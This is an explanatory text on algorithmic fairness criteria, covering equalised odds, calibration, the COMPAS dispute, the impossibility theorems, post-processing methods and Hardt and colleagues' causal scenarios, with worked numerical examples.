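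Hardt and colleagues consider a lender that breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of not defaulting. Approving a defaulter costs this lender 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing a non-defaulter. The 82% chance corresponds to a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. They calculated the most profitable thresholds under five policies.

| Policy | What it requires | Share of maximum profit |
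|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | nothing; each group has its own most profitable threshold | 100% |
| Race-blind | one threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | same approval rate among non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | same approval rates among non-defaulters and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | same approval rate overall | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity costs 7.2% of the maximum profit, equalised odds 19.8%, and demographic parity 30.2%. Equalised odds costs more than equal opportunity because the scores predict default best for white people, the largest group, and of the two, only equal opportunity lets the lender use that extra accuracy.

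The race-blind policy gives up almost no profit, but it satisfies neither equalised odds nor equal opportunity. Under both this policy and the maximum-profit policy, black people who would not default have a much harder time qualifying for loans than other non-defaulters. Under demographic parity, black non-defaulters qualify more easily than others. The equal opportunity thresholds lie between these extremes for every group.

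These percentages describe a stylised lender. The outcome is default on any account, and at a score of 620 the chance of that was 18%, compared with about 2% for default on an individual new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader outcome partly because more frequent defaults make the difference between their two criteria easier to see. The costs also vary with the break-even point. The ordering is more informative than the exact figures because part of it follows from the definitions. Equalised odds adds a constraint to equal opportunity, so it can never be more profitable.

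### When no other method could do better

The lender might hope to lose less by building fairness into the training of the model. Hardt and colleagues prove that this cannot help if the score is good enough. Their Proposition 5.2 concerns the ideal score R\*, the true probability of the outcome given all the features and the group:

R\* = Pr(Y = 1 | X, A).

The proposition is that for any loss function and any oblivious criterion, some predictor derived from R\* and A alone is at least as good as every other predictor that satisfies the criterion, including those that use all the features.

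The proof builds a new predictor from any predictor f that satisfies the criterion. For each applicant, the new predictor draws the features of a random person with the same R\* and the same group, and applies f to those features instead. People with the same R\* and group have the same chance of repaying whatever their other features, so the swap does not change the joint distribution of predictions, groups and outcomes. The expected loss and whether the predictor satisfies any oblivious criterion depend only on that distribution, so they stay the same too. The new predictor uses only R\* and A, so it is a derived predictor.

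Nobody has the ideal score in practice. Theorem 5.6 covers an actual score R̂ by measuring its distance from R\*:

d(R̂, R\*) = the maximum over a, y and t of |Pr(R̂ > t | A = a, Y = y) − Pr(R\* > t | A = a, Y = y)|.

This is the largest difference that any threshold produces in the share of people above it, within any combination of group and outcome. If mistakes cost at most 1, some equalised odds predictor derived from R̂ has an expected loss of at most

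(loss of the best equalised odds predictor) + 2√2 · d(R̂, R\*).

The same bound holds for equal opportunity. For example, if the two scores never differ by more than one percentage point in this sense, the adjusted predictor makes at most about 2.8 more mistakes per 100 people than the best possible one.

Both results compare the adjusted predictor only with others that satisfy the same criterion, so they do not imply that it is accurate or that the adjustment loses little accuracy. Hardt and colleagues advise developers to adjust the output only when they can no longer improve the features or collect more data.

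### Where adjustment falls short

The conditions in these results matter. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs a case in which the adjusted predictor is no more accurate than a coin toss, although an accurate predictor that satisfies equalised odds exists. In this case, half of all people repay. The protected attribute A matches the outcome with probability 1 − ε, and a single feature X matches it with probability 1 − 2ε, independently of A once the outcome is fixed. With ε = 0.05, A matches the outcome 95% of the time and X 90% of the time.

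A learning algorithm that minimises mistakes will predict Ŷ = A and ignore X, because A is more reliable whenever the two disagree. That predictor approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. Its prediction is constant within each group, so an adjustment has no information to use, and the adjusted predictor is wrong half the time. But the rule Ŷ = X satisfies equalised odds and is wrong only 10% of the time.

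Proposition 5.2 still holds, because it applies to the probability R\*, whereas the algorithm kept only a yes-or-no answer. In group 1, R\* is about 0.99 for people with X = 1 and 0.68 for people with X = 0. In group 0, the corresponding values are about 0.32 and 0.01. A threshold of 0.8 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 0 approves exactly the people with X = 1. The developer lost this solution by rounding the probabilities before the adjustment.

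The problem can remain even if the developer keeps the score. If the developer allows only sparse linear models, which can use few features, the best score may again use A alone. Woodworth and colleagues show that the adjusted predictor then has a squared error of 0.25, no better than guessing, whereas another sparse linear model satisfies equalised odds with an error of at most 0.09 when ε = 0.05.

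Woodworth and colleagues also examine finite samples, which Hardt and colleagues set aside. No finite data set can show that a predictor satisfies equalised odds exactly. In a sample with two repayers in one group and three in the other, the true positive rates of a fixed rule can match only at 0 or 1. Woodworth and colleagues give a sample size large enough to distinguish a predictor with no gap from one with a gap of at least α. If the rarest combination of group and outcome makes up a tenth of the population, their formula gives about 103,000 records for a gap of ten percentage points at 95% confidence. This is an upper bound on what the test needs, so fewer may be enough.

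In their remedy, the developer first trains the model under an approximate version of equalised odds, then uses fresh data to adjust the output and reduce the remaining gap. This training is computationally intractable in general for yes-or-no predictors, so they also propose a weaker condition, based on correlations, that makes training feasible for linear models.

Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, examine when equalised odds can be achieved. A deterministic rule, which always gives the same answer for the same features and group, satisfies it only if the rule selects the same share of repayers in both groups and the same share of defaulters in both groups. This is guaranteed if the rule uses only features that are independent of the group given the outcome, like X in the previous example. Otherwise the rule generally fails to satisfy equalised odds, however much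 data the developer has. A randomised predictor can satisfy it while still using information about the applicants, provided the original predictions carry some information about the outcome within each group.

Tang and Zhang also prove that adjusting a yes-or-no prediction is equivalent to training under equalised odds with unnecessary extra constraints. Training under equalised odds directly is therefore never worse in principle, and can be better. They consider this result compatible with Proposition 5.2, which applies to adjusted probabilities.

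Randomisation also has a drawback for individuals, because two applicants from the same group with the same score can receive different decisions by chance. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) treats randomised thresholds and group-specific thresholds as separate moral problems for this reason, and a developer who chooses equal opportunity faces only the problem of group-specific thresholds. Tang and Zhang add that people may misuse the randomness to make the final decisions deterministic again. For instance, an applicant who could reapply without limit would eventually be approved.

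### Comparisons with other methods

Many later papers reported methods that beat adjustment. In Tang and Zhang's experiments on several real data sets, for example, adjustment did not have the lowest error rate. But it left the smallest violation of equalised odds, so the experiments do not show which method would be most accurate at the same level of violation.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that much of the literature compared adjustment with rival methods on unequal terms. Adjustment usually removes the whole gap in error rates between groups, while rival methods leave some of it and so keep more accuracy. They also often start from a different underlying model, which may itself be better.

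To make the gaps comparable, Cruz and Hardt extended the adjustment so that it can leave some difference between the groups' rates. The developer chooses a tolerance r, and each group's point may lie anywhere under its own ROC curve as long as no two groups' rates differ by more than r. The problem is still a linear program. In one of their examples, a tolerance of five percentage points removed the need for randomisation.

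"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" introduced "unprocessing" to make the underlying models comparable. Unprocessing takes a model produced by any fairness method, drops the fairness requirement, and chooses the group thresholds that maximise accuracy, which shows how good the model's scores are. Researchers can then adjust any model's scores to any fairness tolerance and compare the model with the rest on equal terms.

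Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models. The main experiments used five tasks from the US census's American Community Survey, such as predicting income or health insurance coverage. Each task had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records and four racial groups. For each task they trained 1,000 models, using 20 combinations of standard learning algorithms and fairness methods with 50 random settings of each. They picked the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy, adjusted it to every tolerance in steps of 0.01, and tested the results on new data. On all five tasks, the adjusted versions of this one model matched or beat all 1,000 models at every level of violation, within the margin of error.

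On three of the five tasks, a fairness method produced the most accurate model, which gave the developer a better score to adjust like any other. Cruz and Hardt suggest that these methods may benefit from extra computation, since one of them took about ten times as long to train as the standard algorithm.

Cruz and Hardt's results agree with the 2016 theory, which Hardt also co-wrote. Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples did not arise in these data, probably because modern algorithms come close to the ideal score on large tabular data sets. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, where this may not hold. A small data set or a severely restricted model would also be closer to the counterexamples.

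Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, extend the method, using the same geometry to satisfy several criteria approximately at once. They choose a target point under each group's ROC curve, then change as few of the original decisions as possible to reach it. On COMPAS and census income data, they approximately satisfied demographic parity, equalised odds and equal precision together, with close to the smallest possible loss of accuracy. The COMPAS result deserves less weight, since severe problems with how that data set was collected led Cruz and Hardt to exclude it from their study.

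In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) tested eight fairness methods on models trained with synthetic data. An algorithm had generated these data from real records and added noise to protect privacy. Such noise often widens the gaps between groups. They used four data sets, three learning algorithms and twelve levels of privacy, and repeated each experiment 20 times. In 73% of comparisons, methods that adjust predictions gave a better combination of accuracy and fairness than methods that change the training data, and in 79% they did better than methods that change the training algorithm. Angelozzi and Arcolezi attribute this to adjustment working directly on the predictions, while the other methods have to learn a correction from noisy data.

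This support for adjustment is limited. The fairness scores in these comparisons measure gaps in true positive rates and in selection rates, so they do not show how well any method achieves full equalised odds. Angelozzi and Arcolezi also kept most settings at their defaults, although tuning the training-based methods did not change the overall ranking. Together, the benchmarks suggest that a developer with a good score and access to the protected attribute has little to gain from a more complicated method.

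### The levelling-down objection

If no method can avoid the loss of accuracy, one can ask again whether equality is worth having when it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. It applies to the worked example, where equalised odds cut accuracy in group 0 from 80% to 65% without benefiting group 1. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that many fairness measures in current use have this effect, and proposes minimum rates that a model must achieve for every group.

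One reply is to forbid levelling down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* combines equality with a baseline for each group, below which the adjustment may not push it. Suppose that the baseline for group 0 in the worked example is its original true positive rate of 0.8. The lender can still achieve equal opportunity by leaving group 0 alone and approving a third of the applicants in group 1 whom the model refused, which moves group 1 from (0.4, 0.7) to (0.6, 0.8). Compared with levelling down, overall accuracy is 70% instead of 70.6%, and 50 more repayers in each group get loans. But the lender also approves 100 more defaulters in group 1, which may harm them as well as the lender.

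The levelling down under equal opportunity therefore came from the instruction to minimise mistakes, and a slightly different instruction avoids it. Under equalised odds, no adjustment of these predictions can bring group 1 up to group 0's level, because the point (0.2, 0.8) lies outside group 1's parallelogram. A lender that refuses to level down must get better data on group 1 or accept a gap between the groups.

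A related proposal is to maximise accuracy for the worst-served group and accept losses to other groups only when they help that group. In the worked example, this would leave both groups as they were before adjustment. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) discusses such alternatives and also describes using comparisons between groups to check for structural injustice. On this view, an auditor can treat the gap of ten percentage points in the true positive rate as a sign that something is wrong without concluding that the lender should worsen its predictions for group 0. Hardt and colleagues similarly advise treating a violation as a reason to investigate.

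*On the Site of Predictive Justice* argues that a model's worse performance for a systematically disadvantaged group can be grounds for moral criticism in itself, whatever the later effects. On this view, a gap might matter even when closing it helps nobody. It does not follow that levelling down is the right response, since one can criticise the model for performing badly for group 1 and still prefer that it keep performing well for group 0.

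*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* defends adjustment against the further charge that it destroys calibration within groups. The two conflict whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. The paper argues that people do not regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that algorithms should not face a stricter standard. If this is right, the loss of calibration is no reason to rule out adjustment in principle, but the argument does not answer the objection about levelling down.

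### Using race at the moment of decision

All these adjustments require knowing each applicant's group at the time of the decision. If a lender's equal opportunity thresholds were 600 for black applicants and 640 for white applicants, a black applicant with a score of 620 would get a loan and a white applicant with the same score would not, solely because of race. For one of the causal structures they examine, Hardt and colleagues liken such a group-based shift to affirmative action.

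In the United States, this carries a serious legal risk. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics in any part of a credit transaction. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally bars lenders from considering race or sex when they evaluate applicants, and in most cases from asking about race at all. Mortgage lenders are an exception because they must collect such data for monitoring, but that requirement does not permit them to set thresholds with it. The refused white applicant in the example could bring a claim of direct discrimination, and the lender's aim of equalising error rates might not be a defence.

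The problem also affects the maximum-profit policy in the credit score study, which sets a different threshold for each race. Of the five policies, only the race-blind one makes individual decisions without using race, and it satisfies neither equalised odds nor equal opportunity.

A lender could instead use race only during training, to find a model that has similar error rates across groups but does not take race as an input. Woodworth and colleagues' example shows that this can work, since the rule Ŷ = X never uses A. But it depends on having suitable features, and Proposition 5.2 does not guarantee that it will work, because its optimal predictor may use group membership. Nor does Cruz and Hardt's finding that adjusting the most accurate model is hard to improve on. Their adjusted model has a threshold for each racial group, so a lender that may not consider race cannot use it.

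## Why equalised odds and calibration conflict

When base rates differ between groups, equal precision almost always comes with unequal error rates, as it did for the lender in the first example. Researchers proved this in response to a dispute over COMPAS in which both sides had calculated correctly.

In the criminal justice examples below, Y = 1 means that a defendant reoffends, so a false positive is a high-risk label for someone who does not reoffend. Equal opportunity compares people with the favourable outcome, which here is not reoffending, so it would require equal false positive rates.

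### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* covers 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The reporters treated scores of 5 or more as higher risk and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
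| Reoffended, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (share of reoffenders with a low-risk label) | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk label. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely than black defendants to have a low-risk label. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

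Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk label was about equally accurate for both races. It called the gap in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different distributions of scores. In a separate rejoinder, Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel argued that calibration was the right test and that COMPAS passed it. Using the same data, Chouldechova (2017) found in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race and had roughly equal precision at the cutoffs people cared about. But the error rates differed across the whole range of cutoffs, so ProPublica's choice of cutoff did not create the gap.

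The two sides were answering different questions. A judge who sees a score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely they are to get a high score anyway. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

Unequal false positive rates matter because a high-risk label can bring a harsher penalty. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives high-risk defendants one penalty and everybody else a lighter one. If a high-risk label added ten months to a sentence, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of 2.1 months more than white defendants who would not reoffend.

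ProPublica's data also contain a processing error, which left too many reoffenders in the sample. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), correcting it lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The error rates behind ProPublica's accusation barely change, because each one describes only reoffenders or only non-reoffenders. Precision, which is behind Northpointe's defence, depends on the mix of reoffenders and non-reoffenders, so with the same error rates the correction would lower it from 61% to about 52% for the sample as a whole.

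### The identity behind the dispute

A short calculation connects the two sides' figures. Let a group have base rate p, true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR. The share of the group that reoffends and has a high-risk label is p × TPR. The share that does not reoffend but has the label anyway is (1 − p) × FPR. Precision, which Chouldechova calls the positive predictive value (PPV), is the first share divided by the sum of both:

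PPV = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR].

Solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates must be proportional to their odds of reoffending, p / (1 − p), where p is each group's reoffending rate.

Suppose that precision and the true positive rate are both 0.7 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and 350 of them have a high-risk label. Since 70% of the labels are correct, there are 500 labels in total, so 150 of the 500 non-reoffenders have one, a false positive rate of 0.30. In the second group, 210 of the 300 reoffenders have a label and there are 300 labels in total, so 90 of the 700 non-reoffenders have one, a false positive rate of about 0.13.

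When base rates differ, a useful model can satisfy equalised odds and have equal precision across groups only if its precision is 1. If everyone it labels high-risk reoffends, it has no false positives in any group, and its true positive rates can also be equal. But among people labelled low-risk, the share who reoffend is still larger in the group with the higher base rate, so the model's yes-or-no predictions are not calibrated within groups.

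By this identity, the difference in base rates accounts for much, but not all, of the gap that ProPublica found. If white defendants had had the same precision and true positive rate as black defendants, their false positive rate would have been about 27% instead of 23%, still far below 45%. If both groups had instead had the error rates of the whole sample, the higher-risk label would have been correct for 67% of the black defendants who received it and 56% of the white defendants who did. Northpointe's critics could then have objected that the same label implied a different chance of reoffending for each group.

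ProPublica's complaint that COMPAS overstated the number of reoffenders among black defendants and understated it among white defendants does not depend on the difference in base rates. Among black defendants, COMPAS rated 59% as higher risk and 51% reoffended. Among white defendants, it rated 35% as higher risk and 39% reoffended. The ratio of defendants rated higher risk to those who reoffended equals the true positive rate divided by precision, so two groups with equal precision and equal true positive rates would have the same ratio, whatever their base rates. Northpointe's criterion therefore did not require COMPAS to err in opposite directions for the two groups.

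### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores with any number of values. They consider three conditions:

- calibration within groups, in the strict version, where a share r of the people with score r reoffend;
- balance for the positive class, which means that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups;
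- balance for the negative class, which means that non-reoffenders do.

Their theorem is that a score can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction.

The main step of a proof is short. Let m₁ be the average score of a group's reoffenders and m₀ the average score of its non-reoffenders. The average of a calibrated score over the whole group equals the base rate, so

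p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀ = p, which gives m₀ = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − m₁).

If two groups have the same m₁ and m₀ but different base rates, both equations can hold only if prediction is perfect, with m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0. For example, if the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3 and reoffenders in both groups have an average score of 0.7, non-reoffenders must have an average score of 0.30 in the first group and about 0.13 in the second.

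Equalised odds is stricter than the two balance conditions because it requires the whole distribution of scores to match, not just the average. The theorem therefore also rules out satisfying equalised odds and calibration together. The conflict remains under the looser version of calibration, because the scores could be relabelled to meet the strict version while preserving equalised odds.

When base rates are equal, a score can satisfy all three conditions, but not every score does. Giving everyone the base rate as their score satisfies all three, but it cannot distinguish one person from another.

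The conflict arises even with good data and a well-trained model. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the decision maker already knows the true probability of reoffending for every combination of features, and their theorem applies to human judgement as well as to algorithms. Better features help only as far as they bring prediction close to perfect.

Tolerating small violations does not help much either. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Suppose again that base rates are 0.5 and 0.3 and that the score is calibrated, but that the groups' average scores may differ by up to 0.05 in each balance condition. The equation above then implies that, in the group with the higher base rate, the average score must be at least 0.875 for reoffenders and at most 0.125 for non-reoffenders.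 COMPAS is far less accurate than that. In ProPublica's analysis, it ranked pairs of defendants correctly about 64% of the time.

### What a calibrated score can still equalise

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) found in *On Fairness and Calibration* that a calibrated score can satisfy a relaxed version of equalised odds, with a single constraint on error rates across groups. The constraint could be equal average scores for non-reoffenders, or an equal weighted sum of both kinds of error. Satisfying two different constraints of this type would again require perfect prediction.

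The method assumes that nobody can improve the score for the worse-served group, so the only option is to worsen it for the better-served group. The developer replaces the scores of a random share of the better-served group with that group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because a random sample of the group reoffends at the group's base rate.

For example, suppose that non-reoffenders have an average score of 0.25 in group 1, where the base rate is 0.5, and 0.15 in group 0, where the base rate is 0.3. Calibration then implies that reoffenders average 0.75 in group 1 and 0.65 in group 0. To close the gap between non-reoffenders by raising the group 0 average to 0.25, the developer must replace two-thirds of the group's scores with its base rate, 0.3. This lowers the average for reoffenders in group 0 to 0.42, so the gap between reoffenders in the two groups grows from 0.10 to 0.33.

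Sometimes even this is impossible. If non-reoffenders in group 1 had averaged 0.35, replacing every score in group 0 would have raised the average for its non-reoffenders only to 0.30. Pleiss and colleagues met this problem when trying to equalise false positives in the COMPAS data. On census income data they equalised false negatives between men and women, but the gap in false positives widened. The method did little harm only on a set of heart disease records, where the weighted error rates of middle-aged and older patients were already close.

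Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated method could satisfy the constraint with fewer errors than their own, but they do not recommend using it in most cases. Few people would accept a court or a hospital discarding information about individuals at random. Pleiss and colleagues suggest choosing either calibration or equal error rates, and collecting better data on the group with more errors.

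A decision maker can also keep a calibrated score and equalise false positive rates by setting a separate threshold for each group. This leaves the meaning of the score unchanged, but the objections to group-specific thresholds described earlier still apply.

In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a weaker version of calibration called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, and it is compatible with equalised odds outside trivial cases. The conflict remains for a judge who needs a score of 0.6 to mean a 60% chance for everyone.

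### One threshold, two risk distributions

Unequal error rates are easier to accept if they do not reflect unequal treatment, but the rates themselves cannot show whether they do. This is the problem of infra-marginality, introduced earlier with good and bad credit risks. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) credits the first detailed discussion to Ayres's 2002 work on tests for discrimination by human decision makers.

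Suppose that a court knows each defendant's true risk of reoffending, and that the risks in two groups of 1,000 have these distributions:

| Risk of reoffending | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 150 |
| 30% | 200 | 450 |
| 50% | 200 | 400 |
| Base rate | 22% | 35% |

If the court detains everyone with a risk above 40%, it detains 200 people in group 0, of whom 100 would not have reoffended. In group 1 it detains 400, of whom 200 would not have. The false positive rate is 100/780, or about 13%, in group 0 and 200/650, or about 31%, in group 1. The rate is more than twice as high in group 1 even though the court applied the same threshold to everyone.

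Suppose the court lowers the threshold to 20% for group 0 only. It now detains 400 people in that group, of whom 240 would not have reoffended, so the false positive rate rises to 240/780, or about 31%. The two groups' rates now match, but the court detains people with a 30% risk in group 0 and releases people with the same risk in group 1. An auditor who compared only false positive rates would object to the first policy and approve of the second.

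Precision has the same weakness. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) gives an example in which officers search every driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. If the white drivers above this threshold all have a 75% chance and the black drivers above it all have a 50% chance, searches of black drivers succeed less often, and an auditor could wrongly infer bias from the unequal success rates. Northpointe's test is therefore no better than ProPublica's at detecting unequal thresholds.

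Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) that a single threshold gives the best balance between preventing violent crime and the cost of detention, if that cost is the same for everyone. The best policy with equal false positive rates generally needs a separate threshold for each race. A court might, for example, detain white defendants who score above 4 but black defendants only if they score above 6. This policy would either detain more people or prevent less crime than the best single threshold.

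Corbett-Davies and Goel build on this result in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* to challenge the idea that requiring equal error rates encourages developers to collect better data. They trained a model to predict violent reoffending in Broward County, and its false positive rate was much higher for black defendants than for white defendants. The gap did not come from worse information about black defendants, since the area under the ROC curve was 0.76 for them and 0.75 for white defendants.

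They then deliberately made the predictions for black defendants worse by pooling low-risk and high-risk people and giving everyone in the pool its average risk. The false positive rates became equal when the area under the curve for black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing. A developer who cared only about equal false positive rates could therefore achieve them by discarding information.

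These arguments assume that the risk estimates are accurate and that a single threshold is fair. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* acknowledges cases in which detaining members of one group does more social harm, which might justify different thresholds. The arguments also do not show that the gap in any particular court arose without unequal treatment.

### Does fairness require only calibration?

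Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that the theorems do not make unfairness inevitable, because calibration within groups is the only one of the conflicting criteria that fairness might require. In his example, each person receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

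Suppose that the coins land exactly as often as their labels predict:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate of heads | 10/20 | 10/20 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Precision | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Average score of people whose coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Hedden concludes that the algorithm is perfectly fair because it ignores the rooms, uses the only relevant information and makes the best possible predictions. It still violates equalised odds, both balance conditions, equal precision and demographic parity, even though the base rates are equal. If he is right, none of these criteria is necessary for fairness.

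The algorithm in the example satisfies calibration, but this was almost guaranteed because it uses the true probabilities as scores. Hedden therefore argues for calibration separately. If the same score corresponded to different probabilities in different groups, a user would have to treat the score differently depending on the person's group.

Calibration does not guarantee fairness either. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes a bank that scores applicants only by postcode. If 60% of applicants of each race in a postcode repay, everyone there gets a score of 0.6, including people whose own records suggest a 95% chance of repaying. The scores are calibrated by race, but if black applicants live mostly in such postcodes, the bank can use the scores to refuse nearly all black applicants, including creditworthy ones.

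Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi reply to Hedden that people differ from coins in a morally important way. A coin's label describes that coin, while an algorithm that predicts behaviour generalises from other people. They hold that different types of prediction therefore need different fairness constraints (Hertweck 2023, *People are not coins*). Hedden accepts that races, unlike rooms, shape people's features and have been grounds for oppression, but replies that a single case of a fair algorithm violating a criterion is enough to show that the criterion isn't necessary for fairness.

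Both points can be right. The coin example refutes the claim that every fair algorithm must have equal error rates, but it does not show that unequal error rates are harmless when group membership has shaped the features. Lazar and Stone's argument in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, described earlier, depends on background injustice, which is absent from the coin example.

Another reply challenges calibration itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports Lily Hu's argument that an imperfect score cannot be calibrated for every group to which a person belongs, so it never means the same thing for everyone. COMPAS, for example, was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex, since fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Defenders of calibration must therefore explain which groups matter. Lippert-Rasmussen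 goes further, using the hiring argument mentioned earlier in defence of adjustment to deny that a lack of calibration is unfair bias at all.

Other philosophers still treat error rates as evidence of unfairness. Deborah Hellman focuses on the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which can indicate how a decision maker weighs the two mistakes. For COMPAS, the ratio was 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. She regards such a difference as a sign of possible unfairness, not proof, because the ratio also depends on base rates. Hedden likewise allows that violations of the criteria he rejects may be evidence of unfairness.

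Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, tries to avoid choosing between the two criteria by comparing matched people who are alike in everything except a protected attribute, such as race. If the matched groups have the same base rate, equal precision and equal error rates no longer conflict. But matching on race requires separating it from the traits that go with it. Critics who regard race as partly made up of those traits, such as where people live and how the police treat them, doubt that this is possible.

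### Why the base rates differ

The theorems prove that whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, one must choose between equalised odds and calibration. They do not establish which to choose, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one. Baer and colleagues observe that the results turned the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe from a statistical one into a philosophical one.

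The dispute is also partly causal. Base rates of 51% and 39% have the same effect on the false positive rate whether they come from differences in poverty, in behaviour or in how often the police arrest people for the same conduct. The right response depends on the cause. A court might need to support poorer defendants, for example, or to stop treating arrests as a measure of crime. Causal graphs can help explain when each criterion is appropriate, but the counts in the COMPAS table are compatible with many graphs.

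## Two causal structures that produce the same data

Hardt and colleagues proved that even richer data than the COMPAS table, with the exact score of every person in an unlimited sample, might not reveal why two groups differ. They describe two situations that seem to call for opposite judgements of the same kind of score, and choose the numbers so that outcomes, groups and scores have exactly the same joint distribution in both. The proof is in the expanded version of their paper; the conference version only mentions the result and refers readers to the longer text.

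### The two scenarios

In Scenario I, group membership A affects the outcome Y, and the outcome affects a feature X₂:

A → Y → X₂.

X₂ could be the applicant's financial record for a loan, or a driving record for car insurance. Another feature, X₁, reveals the applicant's group, A, but has no other connection to the outcome. An example is the languages an applicant speaks at home. A lender that wanted to be fair would presumably score applicants by X₂ alone. But the groups repay at different rates, so a lender that wants the most accurate score will also use A, or X₁ in its place. Two applicants with the same financial record then get different scores because of their group, which looks like profiling.

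In Scenario II, the group affects wealth X₃, and the chance of repayment depends only on wealth:

A → X₃ → Y.

Here the most accurate score is wealth. Group membership adds no information once the lender knows an applicant's wealth, so applicants with the same wealth get the same score. This score does not seem directly discriminatory, but it violates equalised odds. Among people who repay, members of the richer group are richer on average, so they have higher scores. To satisfy equalised odds, the lender has to include group membership in its formula and lower the richer group's scores.

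| | Scenario I | Scenario II |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | A → Y → X₂ | A → X₃ → Y |
| Most accurate score, R\* | A + X₂ (uses the group) | X₃ (ignores the group) |
| Best score under equalised odds, R̃ | X₂ (ignores the group) | X₃ − A (uses the group) |

### The construction

In this construction, A and Y take the values −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, which simplifies the formulas. Y = 1 still means that a person repays, and half the population belongs to each group. In Scenario I, the chance of each outcome is

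Pr(Y = y | A = a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ay)),

so about 88% of group 1 and 12% of group −1 repay. The feature X₂ has a normal distribution with mean Y and variance 1. It therefore centres on 1 for people who repay and on −1 for people who default, whatever their group.

In Scenario II, wealth within group a is a mixture of two normal distributions, each with variance 1. With probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2a)) a person's wealth comes from the distribution with mean a + 1, and otherwise from the one with mean a − 1. In group 1, this means that 88% of people have wealth centred on 2 and 12% have wealth centred on 0. In group −1, 12% have wealth centred on 0 and 88% have wealth centred on −2. Repayment then follows

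Pr(Y = y | X₃ = x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2yx)).

A person with wealth 0 repays half the time, and a person with wealth 1 repays 88% of the time.

Proposition 6.1 states that Y, A, R\* and R̃ have the same joint distribution in both scenarios, and that in each scenario R\* is the best possible score and R̃ is the best score that satisfies equalised odds.

### Why the distributions match

The joint distribution of A, R\* and Y is the product of three parts: the distribution of the group, the distribution of the score within each group, and the chance of repayment given both. If all three parts are the same across the scenarios, the joint distribution is also the same.

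The group is the easy part, since each has half the population in both scenarios.

Within each group, the score R\* has the same distribution in both scenarios. In Scenario I, X₂ equals Y plus normal noise, so R\* = A + Y + noise. A person in group a has Y = 1 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2a)), in which case R\* has mean a + 1. Otherwise Y = −1 and R\* has mean a − 1. This is the same mixture that defines X₃, which is R\* in Scenario II.

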